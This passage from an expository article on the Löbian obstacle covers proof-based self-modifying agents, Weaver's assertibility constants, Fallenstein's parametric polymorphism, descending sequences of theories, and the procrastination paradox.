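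- If b is an outward action, OK(b) means do(b) → G.
- If b changes the agent itself, OK(b) means do(b) → for every action c of the resulting agent, if do(c), then □T OK(c).

Suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a faster copy. It has to prove that whatever the copy does, T proves the action acceptable. The copy's design guarantees this, because the copy acts only after its checker has accepted such a proof. The agent can verify this by inspecting the checker, without having to infer "OK(c)" from "T proves OK(c)".

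The criterion refers to itself, but unlike the rule Pass(b), it does not permit every action. An outward action has to lead to G, and a proof that the action is acceptable is not enough. Writing 3 and 5 therefore remains forbidden as long as T proves nothing false about the registers.

In return, the agent can no longer conclude anything about what will happen to the registers. It has shown that later actions will come with proofs, but not that the proofs are right, as in the chocolate problem. It could even keep rewriting itself and never write a number, since each rewrite produces an agent whose next rewrite also has a proof.

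In practice, it is hard to tell which of the two clauses applies. A new processor is an ordinary object while the agent is carrying it, but becomes part of the agent once it is running. If attaching it counts as an outward action, the agent has to prove that attaching it leads to G, which requires trusting whatever the processor will later prove. This brings back the obstacle in full, because the agent is judging a change to itself by its effect on the world. An agent that checks only the form of the new program avoids the obstacle, but its approval is no longer a prediction about the world.

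### Four requirements for trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named four abilities that a proof-based agent should have: indefinitely tiling trust, coherent quantified belief, reflective trust and naturalistic trust.

Indefinitely tiling trust requires an endless chain of agents in which each can approve the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. If that level is T, the chain T+n meets the strength requirement but eventually ends.

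Coherent quantified belief is the ability to go from "every case is provable" to the general claim. Weaver proved that an agent cannot fully meet this requirement. He was not worried by a theory that merely proves each case without proving the general claim. For example, a computer can check for any particular n that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 nines, but there may be no single reason it holds for every n. A problem arises only when the agent has also proved that it can prove every case.

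An agent has reflective trust if it can rely on a result it knows it could prove, without going through the proof. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver gave the example of a spaceship builder who has a program work out a tedious proof that the ship will not blow up. Like the machine with the assistant, a builder who reasons within a fixed theory cannot go ahead on the program's report alone.

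Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, describes a similar problem in the standard logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use for knowledge and belief. The logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema with "knows" in place of "proves". If the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3", Löb's argument applies and the logic implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false. The standard logic of belief has only the weaker axiom that an agent's beliefs do not contradict each other, but it has the same problem. Ahrenbach proposed two logics with weaker axioms to avoid this.

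Naturalistic trust extends the same attitude to reasoning that takes place elsewhere in the world. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), Fallenstein considered a theorem prover that displays a lemma once it has proved the lemma, or proved that it is provable, or proved that it is provably provable, and so on. Even an agent that may act on any of these results can't use the lemma if it doesn't know how many "provable"s apply, but it can act if the display also shows the number.

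Fallenstein thought the agent might be right to insist on the number, and argued this with a story about a young mathematician. She accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor accepts it, and she has checked that her advisor uses the same standards of proof. Her advisor accepted it from an earlier advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has a reason to accept the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it. The number on the display prevents this. A prover that accepts a lemma because another one showed it with the number 1584 must show it with at least 1585, so within 1585 steps back there must be a prover that found an actual proof. Fallenstein expected any satisfactory solution to contain something that decreases along the chain in this way.

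The same worry applies to a line of successors, although the line runs into the future and the story runs into the past. A parent relies on its successor's proofs, which may rely on the next successor's proofs, so each agent could leave the work to the next one forever.

None of the four requirements mentions G. They concern which proofs an agent may rely on, not what it uses them for, so an agent that somehow met all four could still approve a successor with a barnacle.

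### Accepting a conclusion and permitting an action

Weaver also distinguished two kinds of trust. An agent may want to use another agent's conclusion as a reason for its own action, or it may want to let the other agent act independently. The first is easier because the agent knows which statement it is relying on when it decides. In the spaceship example, the statement is that the ship will not blow up, and a rule that permits action on "this statement is assertible" is enough. An independent successor will reach conclusions that the parent never sees, so the parent has to vouch for all of them beforehand.

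Weaver's simplest remedy was to let the second agent only prove theorems and leave everything else to the first agent. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its own program it may rewrite. But that restriction depends on the same boundary between the agent and the world that causes trouble for hard-wired goals. The remedy also doesn't help when a successor must act in its parent's absence, as when the successor is a spacecraft too far away to wait for instructions.

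For successors that do act, Weaver used his predicate "assertible", which his system can prove applies to each of its own theorems. Call G 2-fold assertible if it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on for higher numbers. Each extra level makes the claim weaker. A parent that accepts a proof that G is 9-fold assertible can build a successor that must prove that G is 8-fold assertible. Whatever the successor proves is assertible, so its proof would make G 9-fold assertible, as the parent requires. That successor can build one that must prove 7-fold assertibility, and so on, until the number reaches zero after nine steps.

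Weaver continued the chain by replacing the numbers with an endless list of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, because they would have to decrease forever. But any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. For example, 3, 2 and 1 satisfy the first two. Adding the axioms to a consistent theory therefore creates no contradiction.

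Each agent acts only if it proves that the action makes G assertible to the degree given by its own constant. The first agent can then approve the second:

1. build → the successor takes some action b
2. build → the theory proves "if the successor takes b, then G is κ₂-fold assertible"
3. build → the statement in quotation marks is assertible, because every theorem is
4. build → "the successor takes b" is assertible, because it is true
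5. build → it is assertible that G is κ₂-fold assertible
6. build → G is κ₁-fold assertible, because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1

The parent never needs the soundness schema, but it must prove line 1, that the successor will act, which the 2013 derivation did not require. Weaver suggested changing G so that finding nothing after an exhaustive search counts as an acceptable outcome, which serves the same purpose as ∅.

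All the agents reason in the same theory, so successors lose no mathematical strength. Their criteria look stricter at each step, but Weaver considered them effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values. He admitted the method was nonstandard, and suggested thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

The parent still cannot infer G from "G is κ₁-fold assertible". Weaver's guarantee, which comes from outside the system, requires a sound base theory. For the system with the constants, he only assumed that a version of this guarantee holds.

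The soundness condition matters because consistency is not enough. The theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but with it as a base, Weaver's system proves that 0 = 1 is provable, and therefore that it is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, an agent that may act on assertible statements could then do anything. Weaver also noted that the criteria in his chain break his own rule that "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits. He outlined a repair that uses infinite degrees of assertibility, but did not develop it.

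In the 2014 interview, Weaver preferred Fallenstein's approach, parametric polymorphism, which also keeps one theory for all agents but weakens what they promise. The theory Tκ is T with a new symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and one new axiom for each formula φ: if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps. When the parent considers a successor with the same rule, it can conclude from the successor's proofs only that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. But building the successor takes one step, so the whole plan is safe for κ steps, as the parent's rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Because κ could be any natural number, an outside observer can conclude that the agents' actions are safe for any finite number of steps. The agents themselves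 can't prove that their line of successors is safe forever, or even that κ is greater than 0. Fallenstein's first proof, in the 2012 post, had a flaw, and a new version followed within days. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts a weaker guarantee, but without exact proofs: approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. The κ method works better for goals that can be divided into steps, such as never writing a wrong pair of numbers, than for goals such as eventually filling the registers. A promise about the next κ steps does not rule out endless delay.

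## The first descending sequences of theories

Another way to keep a chain of agents going is to give each agent its own theory. The levels T, T+1, T+2 and so on run out because a designer builds them upwards from T, so any descent through them ends at T. A descending sequence avoids this because it is an infinite list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. In the usual shorthand, one theory "trusts" another if it proves the other's soundness schema. A parent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₂, and no agent needs the soundness schema for its own theory.

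The list has to be infinite because theories cannot trust each other in a circle. Suppose that A trusts B and B trusts A. Then B proves that A is consistent. A proves that B has such a proof, since checking a proof is a calculation. Because A trusts B, A then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem A is inconsistent. Longer circles fail in the same way.

Logicians studied descending sequences of theories long before anyone applied them to agents. In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) contrasted them with ascending hierarchies, in which a mathematician starts from an accepted theory, adds axioms for its soundness, and repeats. Each level then rests on one already accepted. In a descending hierarchy, each theory assumes that the next is sound, and the sequence never reaches an accepted starting point. Visser called these theories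 "thoroughly ungrounded".

### Whether the definition describes any theories

The simplest descending sequence has this definition:

Tₙ = PA + the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", one for each formula φ

The definition looks circular, because T₀ depends on T₁, which depends on T₂, and so on without end. Nothing may fit such a definition, just as no ordinary numbers satisfy the axioms for Weaver's constants, or too many things may fit it. For example, if the only condition on a sequence of numbers is that each xₙ equals xₙ₊₁, infinitely many sequences satisfy it, such as 5, 5, 5 and so on.

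A recursive definition of logical theories has exactly one solution. Will Sawin and Fallenstein found the proof at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and Stiennon wrote it up in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

The proof that at least one list exists relies on the fact that a computer can write down the axioms of Tₙ without working out what Tₙ₊₁ proves. It only needs a formula that means "x is an axiom of Tₙ", with n as a variable. This formula has to refer to itself, because the axioms of Tₙ mention proofs from the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, which the same formula describes. Diagonalization makes this possible by using Gödel's coding to produce formulas that refer to their own code numbers. Programmers use a similar trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

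To show that there is only one list, suppose that U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on fit the definition, and that V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on fit it too. Let E be the claim that Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems for every n. Ordinary induction is no help, because each case depends on the next one and there is no first case to start from. Löb's theorem is enough, however. It implies that PA proves E if PA proves "if PA proves E, then E". The argument for that statement is as follows:

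1. Suppose that PA proves E.
2. Every Uₙ contains PA, so Uₙ proves E too.
3. Uₙ therefore proves that Uₙ₊₁ and Vₙ₊₁ have the same theorems.
4. From its axioms "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", Uₙ can now derive "if Vₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". These are the axioms of Vₙ.
5. Uₙ therefore proves everything that Vₙ proves. By the same argument with U and V exchanged, Vₙ proves everything that Uₙ proves, so E holds.

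Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, use a similar technique called reflexive induction, which they credit to the logician Schmerl. To prove a claim for every member of an ordering, it is enough to prove that the claim holds for a member whenever the theory proves it for all earlier members. Löb's theorem takes the place of the starting point in ordinary induction.

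The uniqueness theorem covers many other circular definitions. Stiennon showed that both Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem follow from it. For example, suppose a theory contains the axiom that it is consistent. The inconsistent theory, which proves every statement, fits that description, so by the theorem it is the only theory that does.

### Why the plain sequence collapses

A list of inconsistent theories also fits the definition of the plain descending sequence. Suppose every theory in the list proves every statement. Then "Tₙ₊₁ proves φ" holds for every φ, and PA can prove this. The axioms of Tₙ therefore imply every φ, so Tₙ is inconsistent, as we supposed. Since only one list fits the definition, every theory in the plain sequence is inconsistent.

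Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument shows where the contradiction comes from. It turns proofs in T₀ into proofs in T₁ by renumbering the theories:

1. Suppose that T₀ proves 0 = 1. The proof uses axioms of PA and a finite number of axioms of the form "if T₁ proves φ, then φ".
2. Add one to the label of every theory in the proof, so that T₁ becomes T₂, any mention of T₂ becomes T₃, and so on.
3. The altered axioms now have the form "if T₂ proves φ, then φ", so they are axioms of T₁. The last line is still 0 = 1, since it mentions no theory. T₁ therefore proves 0 = 1.
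4. This argument works inside T₀, so T₀ proves "if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1".
5. T₀ also has the axiom "if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, T₀ proves that T₁ does not prove it.
6. T₀ therefore proves that T₀ does not prove 0 = 1. This is its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem T₀ is inconsistent.

Because the labels are numbers, a correct calculation about T₁ may become incorrect when renumbering changes a 1 to a 2. The uniqueness theorem avoids this problem. If we delete T₀, the remaining list T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on fits the same definition as the original. PA therefore proves that T₀ and T₁ have the same theorems, which is enough for step 4.

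The same collapse can occur with a weaker kind of trust, in which each theory in a list proves only that the next is consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that if a machine can generate such a list, and its theories are consistent and contain PA, then PA cannot prove the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Pakhomov and Walsh gave a new proof of this, which also works by deleting the first theory. Call a list "good" if T₀ is consistent, each theory proves that the next is consistent, and PA proves that each of them does so. Let D be the statement that a good list exists. In PA + D, one can argue that T₀ is consistent and proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ also contains PA, so it proves that the list from T₁ onwards is good, and therefore proves D. Since T₀ is consistent, so is PA + D. PA + D therefore proves its own consistency,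 so it is inconsistent, and no good list exists.

This result still allows an infinite sequence of theories in which PA can prove each individual case of one theory trusting the next, as long as PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in the sequence trusts the next.

### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff repaired the plain sequence by making each theory's trust depend on a condition:

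Tₙ = PA + the axioms "if ψ(n), then if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", one for each formula φ

The condition ψ(n) means "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF".

For any particular n, checking the condition ψ(n) is a finite calculation. If ZF is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so PA can prove each ψ(n) by carrying out the calculation. Tₙ contains PA, so it also proves ψ(n), and therefore proves the entire soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ without the condition.

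The statement "ψ(n) for all n", or C for short, means that ZF is consistent. PA does not prove C. ZF proves everything about numbers that PA does, so if PA proved C, ZF would prove its own consistency.

The renumbering argument needs C. Suppose a proof in T₀ relies on T₁₀₀₀ trusting T₁₀₀₁, which T₀ can confirm by checking ψ(1000). After renumbering, the proof relies on T₁₀₀₁ trusting T₁₀₀₂, which T₀ can confirm by checking ψ(1001). But step 4 of the collapse is about every possible proof of 0 = 1 in T₀, and such proofs can mention theories arbitrarily far down the list. To show that the renumbering always works, T₀ would have to prove ψ(n) for all n at once.

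A condition about contradictions in PA would not be enough. T₀ trusts T₁, which contains PA, so T₀ would prove that PA is consistent. It could then prove that the condition holds for every n, and the renumbering would succeed.

PA+1 and PA+2 also fail, because every theory in the list contains them too. For example, T₅ trusts T₆, which contains PA, so T₅ contains PA+1. By the same reasoning, T₆ contains PA+1, so T₅ contains PA+2. Since the list never ends, we can repeat this argument to show that T₅ contains PA+k for every finite k. The condition therefore has to involve a theory stronger than all of these, such as ZF.

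This also helps the agents. In a chain that counts down from PA+7, the last agent reasons in plain PA and can't prove that the hydra always dies. In the repaired sequence, every agent can prove it. Each successor is still somewhat weaker than its predecessor, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. But every theory in the sequence is at least as strong as PA+k for every finite k, so the sequence provides what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called indefinitely tiling trust.

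### A condition that fails at 3

A simpler condition makes it easier to see how the axioms work. Suppose that ψ(n) means "n is less than 3". The sequence then consists of familiar theories:

| Theory | Condition | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 0 is less than 3 (true) | PA+3 |
| T₁ | 1 is less than 3 (true) | PA+2 |
| T₂ | 2 is less than 3 (true) | PA+1 |
| T₃ | 3 is less than 3 (false) | PA |
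| T₄ and all later theories | false | PA |

Every extra axiom of T₃ begins "if 3 is less than 3". PA proves that 3 is not less than 3, so these axioms add nothing and T₃ is just PA. T₂ adds the soundness schema for T₃, which makes it PA+1. In the same way, T₁ is PA+2 and T₀ is PA+3.

T₂ proves that T₃ is consistent. If renumbering worked here, it would turn this proof into a proof in T₃ that T₄ is consistent. But T₃ and T₄ are both PA, so PA would prove its own consistency. The renumbering fails because the original proof uses the fact that 2 is less than 3, and the altered proof would need 3 to be less than 3.

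An agent that starts at T₀ in this sequence can make only three rewrites. The sequence with the ZF condition would end the same way if ZF were inconsistent. If N were the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, T₀ would be PA+N and the theory at position N would be plain PA. If ZF is consistent, there is no such N, and every theory in the sequence trusts the next.

### Why the repaired theories are consistent

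Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved that the repaired theories are consistent by looking for the first false line in a supposed proof of 0 = 1. They carried out the argument in a theory S, which extends PA with a predicate "true" for statements of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem allows this, because the predicate does not apply to statements that contain it. S is sound, and it is also weak enough that ZF proves everything S proves about numbers. The argument in S is as follows:

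1. Suppose that T₀ proves 0 = 1. The last line of the proof is false, so the proof has a first false line.
2. This line is not an axiom of PA, since those are true. It does not follow from earlier lines, since they are all true and the rules of logic preserve truth. It must therefore be one of the extra axioms, "if ψ(0), then if T₁ proves φ, then φ".
3. For that axiom to be false, ψ(0) must be true, T₁ must prove φ, and φ must be false.
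4. T₁ has therefore proved something false. Its proof also has a first false line, which must be one of T₁'s extra axioms. It follows that ψ(1) is true and that T₂ has proved something false.
5. The same reasoning applies to T₂, T₃ and every later theory, so ψ(n) is true for all n. ZF is therefore consistent.

S thus proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. Then S would prove that it is, because a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ can be checked line by line, and S would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. Since ZF proves everything S proves about numbers, ZF would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is consistent.

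The later theories are consistent too. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove this by checking the proof of a contradiction. But T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to T₁ and T₂, and so on down the list.

In the plain sequence, the search for a false line goes from T₀ to T₁ to T₂ and so on forever, so it never rules out a contradiction. The search can go on forever in the repaired sequence only if every ψ(n) is true, so a contradiction in T₀ would give a proof that ZF is consistent.

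A shorter proof uses the comparison with PA+N. A comment on the post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* attributes it to Jacob Hilton, and Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, used a version of it. This time the argument takes place in ZF:

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. T₀ is then equivalent to PA+N. ZF proves that PA+N is consistent for every N, so T₀ is consistent.
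3. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

The rest of the proof is as before. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify this and would then prove its own consistency.

Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, gave nearly the same construction and the same short argument, and credited the technique to Visser's 1988 paper. Logicians therefore had the main idea 25 years before the work on tiling agents. In their version, Tₙ trusts the next theory only if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. They also noted that known descending sequences generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks. It is hard, and perhaps impossible, to build one from theories that mathematicians would have studied for other reasons.

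### What T₀ proves about ZF

The condition that prevents the collapse also leads to a false theorem. To derive it, add the statement C, "ψ(n) for all n", to every theory in the repaired sequence:

1. C implies ψ(n), so Tₙ + C meets the condition in its axioms and trusts Tₙ₊₁.
2. It also trusts Tₙ₊₁ + C. If Tₙ₊₁ + C proves φ, then Tₙ₊₁ proves "if C, then φ". That statement therefore holds, and since C is an axiom, φ holds too.
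3. The theories T₀ + C, T₁ + C, T₂ + C and so on therefore form a plain descending sequence, with PA + C in place of PA.
4. Every plain descending sequence is inconsistent, so T₀ contradicts C.
5. T₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n.

T₀ proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, this existential statement is false, but a consistent theory can still prove a false statement of this kind. T₀ also proves, for each particular number, that it does not code such a proof. These theorems are all true together only in nonstandard models. The same argument applies to every later theory, so all the theories in the sequence are unsound.

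T₀ proves that the list eventually reaches a theory whose condition fails, which is therefore only PA. So an agent that reasons in T₀ will also falsely conclude that its line of successors must end, although it can prove, for any particular n, that the agent at position n can approve the next.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* sketches a similar result for truth instead of proof. It starts with an infinite list of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that mention predicates further down the list. The difficulty comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's paradox, which uses an infinite list of sentences that each mean "all the later sentences are false". If the first sentence is true, all the others are false. But then everything after the second sentence is false, so the second is true, a contradiction. The first sentence must therefore be false, and the same argument shows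 that every other sentence is false. But then each sentence is also true, because all the sentences after it are false.

With no condition on the predicates, a theory can carry out this whole argument and contradict itself. With Herreshoff's condition, the theory can refute each sentence separately but lacks the general statement needed to combine the cases, so it may be consistent. It is still unsound, because the sentences can't all be false if the truth predicates describe ordinary sentences correctly.

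### Whether the false theorem matters

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded that the false theorem rules out this family of theories as the basis for an agent. Replacing ZF with another theory does not help, because T₀ proves, for any condition ψ, that ψ fails for some n. If ψ does fail, as "n is less than 3" does, the chain of trust ends there. If ψ never fails, T₀ is unsound. A more general theorem shows that writing the axioms differently can't avoid the problem either, as long as each theory fully trusts the next.

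The error would arguably be harmless in practice. The agent will never come across the number that supposedly codes a contradiction, because no such number exists. T₀ is also consistent, so its finite calculations and the Π1 statements it proves are correct. An agent that uses T₀ will not write 3 and 5 in the registers, and it can rely on a proof that a valve never opens.

The argument fails for goals with no deadline. Suppose an agent must ensure that the pumps in a mine eventually restart after a repair. It could connect them to a computer that checks one number after another and starts the pumps when it finds a contradiction in ZF. T₀ proves that the computer will eventually find one, so the plan satisfies the agent's criterion of action. In fact the search never ends, and the mine floods. The agent might press the switch instead, but its criterion also permits the plan that fails. If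 the pumps had to start within a day, the agent could not make this mistake, because the computer's work over a day is a finite calculation.

Because T₀ proves the false theorem that ZF is inconsistent, adding the soundness schema for ZF to T₀ would produce a contradiction. An agent based on T₀ could therefore never consistently accept that proofs in ZF are reliable in general. On that basis, it could not rely on most of the proofs that human mathematicians write, or on the parent in the 2013 design with sensors, which uses ZF to reason about its successor's environment.

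The error may matter little for an agent that only has to avoid certain outcomes or meet fixed deadlines. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a theory that would work for goals in general, and for that their judgment seems right. Fallenstein later found a descending sequence of sound theories by requiring each theory to prove only that the next is consistent.

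## Why an infinite chain of full trust must be unsound

Herreshoff's condition keeps the theories in the repaired sequence consistent but makes each of them prove a false statement. Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved that better axioms cannot avoid this for any list of theories that agents could actually use. Yudkowsky wrote up the result in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), a short technical note named after the story behind the proof.

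### The button

An agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares gave the agent's reasoning, which comes down to four lines:

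1. If the agent waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or wait again.
2. It will wait again only if it has proved that a press will come later.
3. If it has proved that a press will come later, then a press will come later.
4. A press will therefore come in either case, so the agent can wait now.

The agent waits. At the next step it reasons in the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button.

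Lines 1 and 2 follow from the agent's program. Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema, "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ is "a press will come later". Without line 3, the agent would know only that its later self had a proof, which is not enough to justify waiting.

The argument resembles a recursive program with no stopping condition. A program can compute 5! as 5 × 4!, and 4! as 4 × 3!, because it eventually reaches a case it can compute directly. But the agent, at each step, defers the question of who will press the button to the next step, so the question is never settled.

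The paradox depends on the goal having no deadline. The goal is for the button to be pressed at some time, so no single step of waiting makes it fail. Even after a million steps, a press at the next step would still fully achieve it. If the goal were instead that nobody ever presses the button, a failure would happen at a particular step, and the agent that pressed would have relied on a false proof about its own action.

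If the press had to come before noon, the agent could not wait at the last step before noon, because a consistent theory can't prove that a later press would be in time. The paradox would also be prevented if delay reduced the reward. If a press earned $20 now and 10% less with each step of delay, waiting could earn at most $18, and a consistent theory would not prove that waiting was at least as good as pressing now.

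An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button immediately. It can't prove line 3, so it can't justify waiting, and in Fallenstein and Soares's version it presses whenever it can't justify waiting. The lack of trust that blocks a harmless rewrite also stops the agent from leaving its work to a copy that will leave it to another copy. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. They added that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around the obstacle, has almost the same problem with the button.

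### The theorem and its proof

The agent in the story uses one theory throughout, and a theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent anyway. The theorem shows that giving each agent a different theory doesn't remove the paradox. It applies to an infinite list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on that meets three conditions:

- Each theory contains PA, and a program can list its axioms.
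- Each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
- A formula of arithmetic defines the list, which means that it picks out, for each number n, a program that lists the axioms of Tₙ.

The conclusion is that these theories have only nonstandard models. None of them is true of the ordinary numbers.

Yudkowsky's note used the third condition without stating it. The proof needs it because one sentence has to refer to every theory in the list, and a sentence of arithmetic can do this only through a formula. The condition rules out little in practice. If each agent's program determines the theory that its successor will use, a computer could start from the first agent and generate the whole list, and a formula can describe that computation.

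For the proof, imagine one agent for each theory. Agent n reasons in Tₙ and has one chance to press the button, at step n. Let Later(n) mean "some agent after agent n presses". Agent n presses unless Tₙ proves Later(n):

Press(n) ↔ ¬□Tₙ Later(n)

This rule refers to itself, because Later(n) is about what later agents do under the same rule. Diagonalization provides a formula that satisfies it. The argument is then a formal version of the story:

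1. By the rule, either agent n+1 presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1). Tₙ proves this from the definition.
2. Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1), then Later(n+1)", which is an entry in the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
3. Tₙ therefore proves that either agent n+1 presses or some agent after it does. This is Later(n).
4. Since every Tₙ proves Later(n), the rule implies that no agent ever presses.
5. Later(n) is therefore false for every n, and each theory has proved something false.

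Step 1 assumes that Tₙ can prove which theory comes next. If a program generates the list, Tₙ can prove this by calculation. If a formula defines the list but no program generates it, Tₙ may be unable to prove it. In that case, we can add to every theory all the true statements about which theory is at which position, and repeat the argument. The added statements are true, so they can't be the source of the error.

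The paradox doesn't need agents with unlimited time to think. The rule says that agent n presses only if Tₙ has no proof of Later(n) of any length, which no finite search can establish. A real agent would stop looking after a while and press. But if each theory has its trust in the next as an axiom, steps 1 to 3 make a short proof, so an agent with a moderate limit on its search would find it and wait. The limit has to grow slightly with n, because larger numbers take longer to write.

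### How much trust is too much

The proof uses only one entry from each soundness schema, the one for Later(n+1). The sentence Later(n+1) means "there is a later agent m such that no number codes a proof of Later(m) in Tₘ". If a program generates the list, this is a Σ2 sentence, which has the form "there is a number such that every number passes a certain check". Another example is "there is a day after which the alarm never sounds". A theory is Σ2-sound if all the Σ2 sentences it proves are true.

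Therefore, even a parent that trusts its successor only about Σ2 sentences trusts it too much. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) gives the corresponding theorem: no program can generate an infinite list of Σ2-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Σ2-sound. Walsh leaves open the case of lists that a program can compute only in the limit, by guessing each entry and revising the guess a finite number of times. The result for full trust covers these lists too, because a formula can define them.

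Pakhomov and Walsh showed that the definability condition is unnecessary for a stronger notion of soundness. Their result covers theories that contain a base theory called ACA₀ and describe sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence in this language has the form "every set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property", such as "every non-empty set of numbers has a smallest member". A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all the Π¹₁ sentences it proves are true. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories of this kind in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound.

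*Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) repeats their short proof, which again deletes the first theory of a list. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists, and reason in ACA₀ + D:

1. The first theory, T₀, is Π¹₁-sound, so it is consistent with every true statement of the form "some set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property".
2. One of these true statements is that some set codes the rest of the sequence, from T₁ onwards, with each theory proving that the next is Π¹₁-sound.
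3. T₀ itself proves that T₁ is Π¹₁-sound. Together with the statement in line 2, it therefore proves D.
4. T₀ is consistent with that statement, so ACA₀ + D is consistent.

ACA₀ + D thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false. The argument covers every sequence because a set of numbers can code any list of theories, even a list that no formula defines.

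### A time that no number names

T₀ proves that some later agent will press the button. If a program generates the list, then for each ordinary number n, T₀ also proves that agent n doesn't press, because it can check Tₙ's proof of Later(n) line by line and apply the rule. Logicians call a theory ω-inconsistent when, like T₀, it proves that something happens at some step but also proves, for each particular step, that it doesn't happen then.

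This need not be a contradiction, because each proof is finite and can rule out only finitely many steps. The lecture notes *Integers can be infinite* use the same fact to construct a number larger than every ordinary one. They add a new symbol a to PA, with the axioms a ≠ 0, a ≠ 1, a ≠ 2 and so on. As with Weaver's constants, the new axioms create no contradiction, because every finite set of them is true of some ordinary number.

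In any model of T₀, the time when someone presses the button is a number like a, later than every step that anyone could count to. Adding a to PA is harmless because the larger theory proves nothing new about ordinary arithmetic. But T₀ proves a false sentence in the language of arithmetic, and the agent bases its decision to wait on that sentence.

Experience won't correct the mistake, because the agent never observes anything that conflicts with a press "at some later step". Each step that passes without a press rules out only one possible time, which T₀ had already ruled out.

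It would help if the agent could infer "never" from separate proofs of "not at step n" for every n. Logicians call this the ω-rule. It has infinitely many premises, so no computer could check a proof that used it. In T₀, it would also produce a contradiction, since T₀ proves that someone presses.

Theories of truth can have the same defect. In 1985, the philosopher Vann McGee showed that a broad family of them is ω-inconsistent. In McGee's proof, a sentence is "ω-true" if it stays true no matter how many times "it is true that" is added to the front. The proof depends on a sentence that is equivalent to the claim that it is not ω-true itself. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) derives the result from Löb's theorem and shows that a single use of the ω-rule would make these theories inconsistent.

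### Truth predicates instead of provability

Replacing "Tₙ proves" with "it is true that" turns the rule for pressing the button into Yablo's paradox. Agent n then presses exactly when no later agent presses, which leads to the same contradiction as Yablo's list of sentences. According to *Theoremizing Yablo's Paradox* (2014), Yablo designed the paradox in 1993 to show that paradoxes need not involve self-reference. Each sentence in the list refers only to later sentences, just as each agent considers only later agents.

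Provability in a single ordinary theory doesn't cause this trouble. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) considers a list in which each sentence means "no later sentence in this list is provable". A consistent theory doesn't prove any of them, and a 1-consistent theory doesn't refute any of them either, so they are undecidable, like Gödel's sentence.

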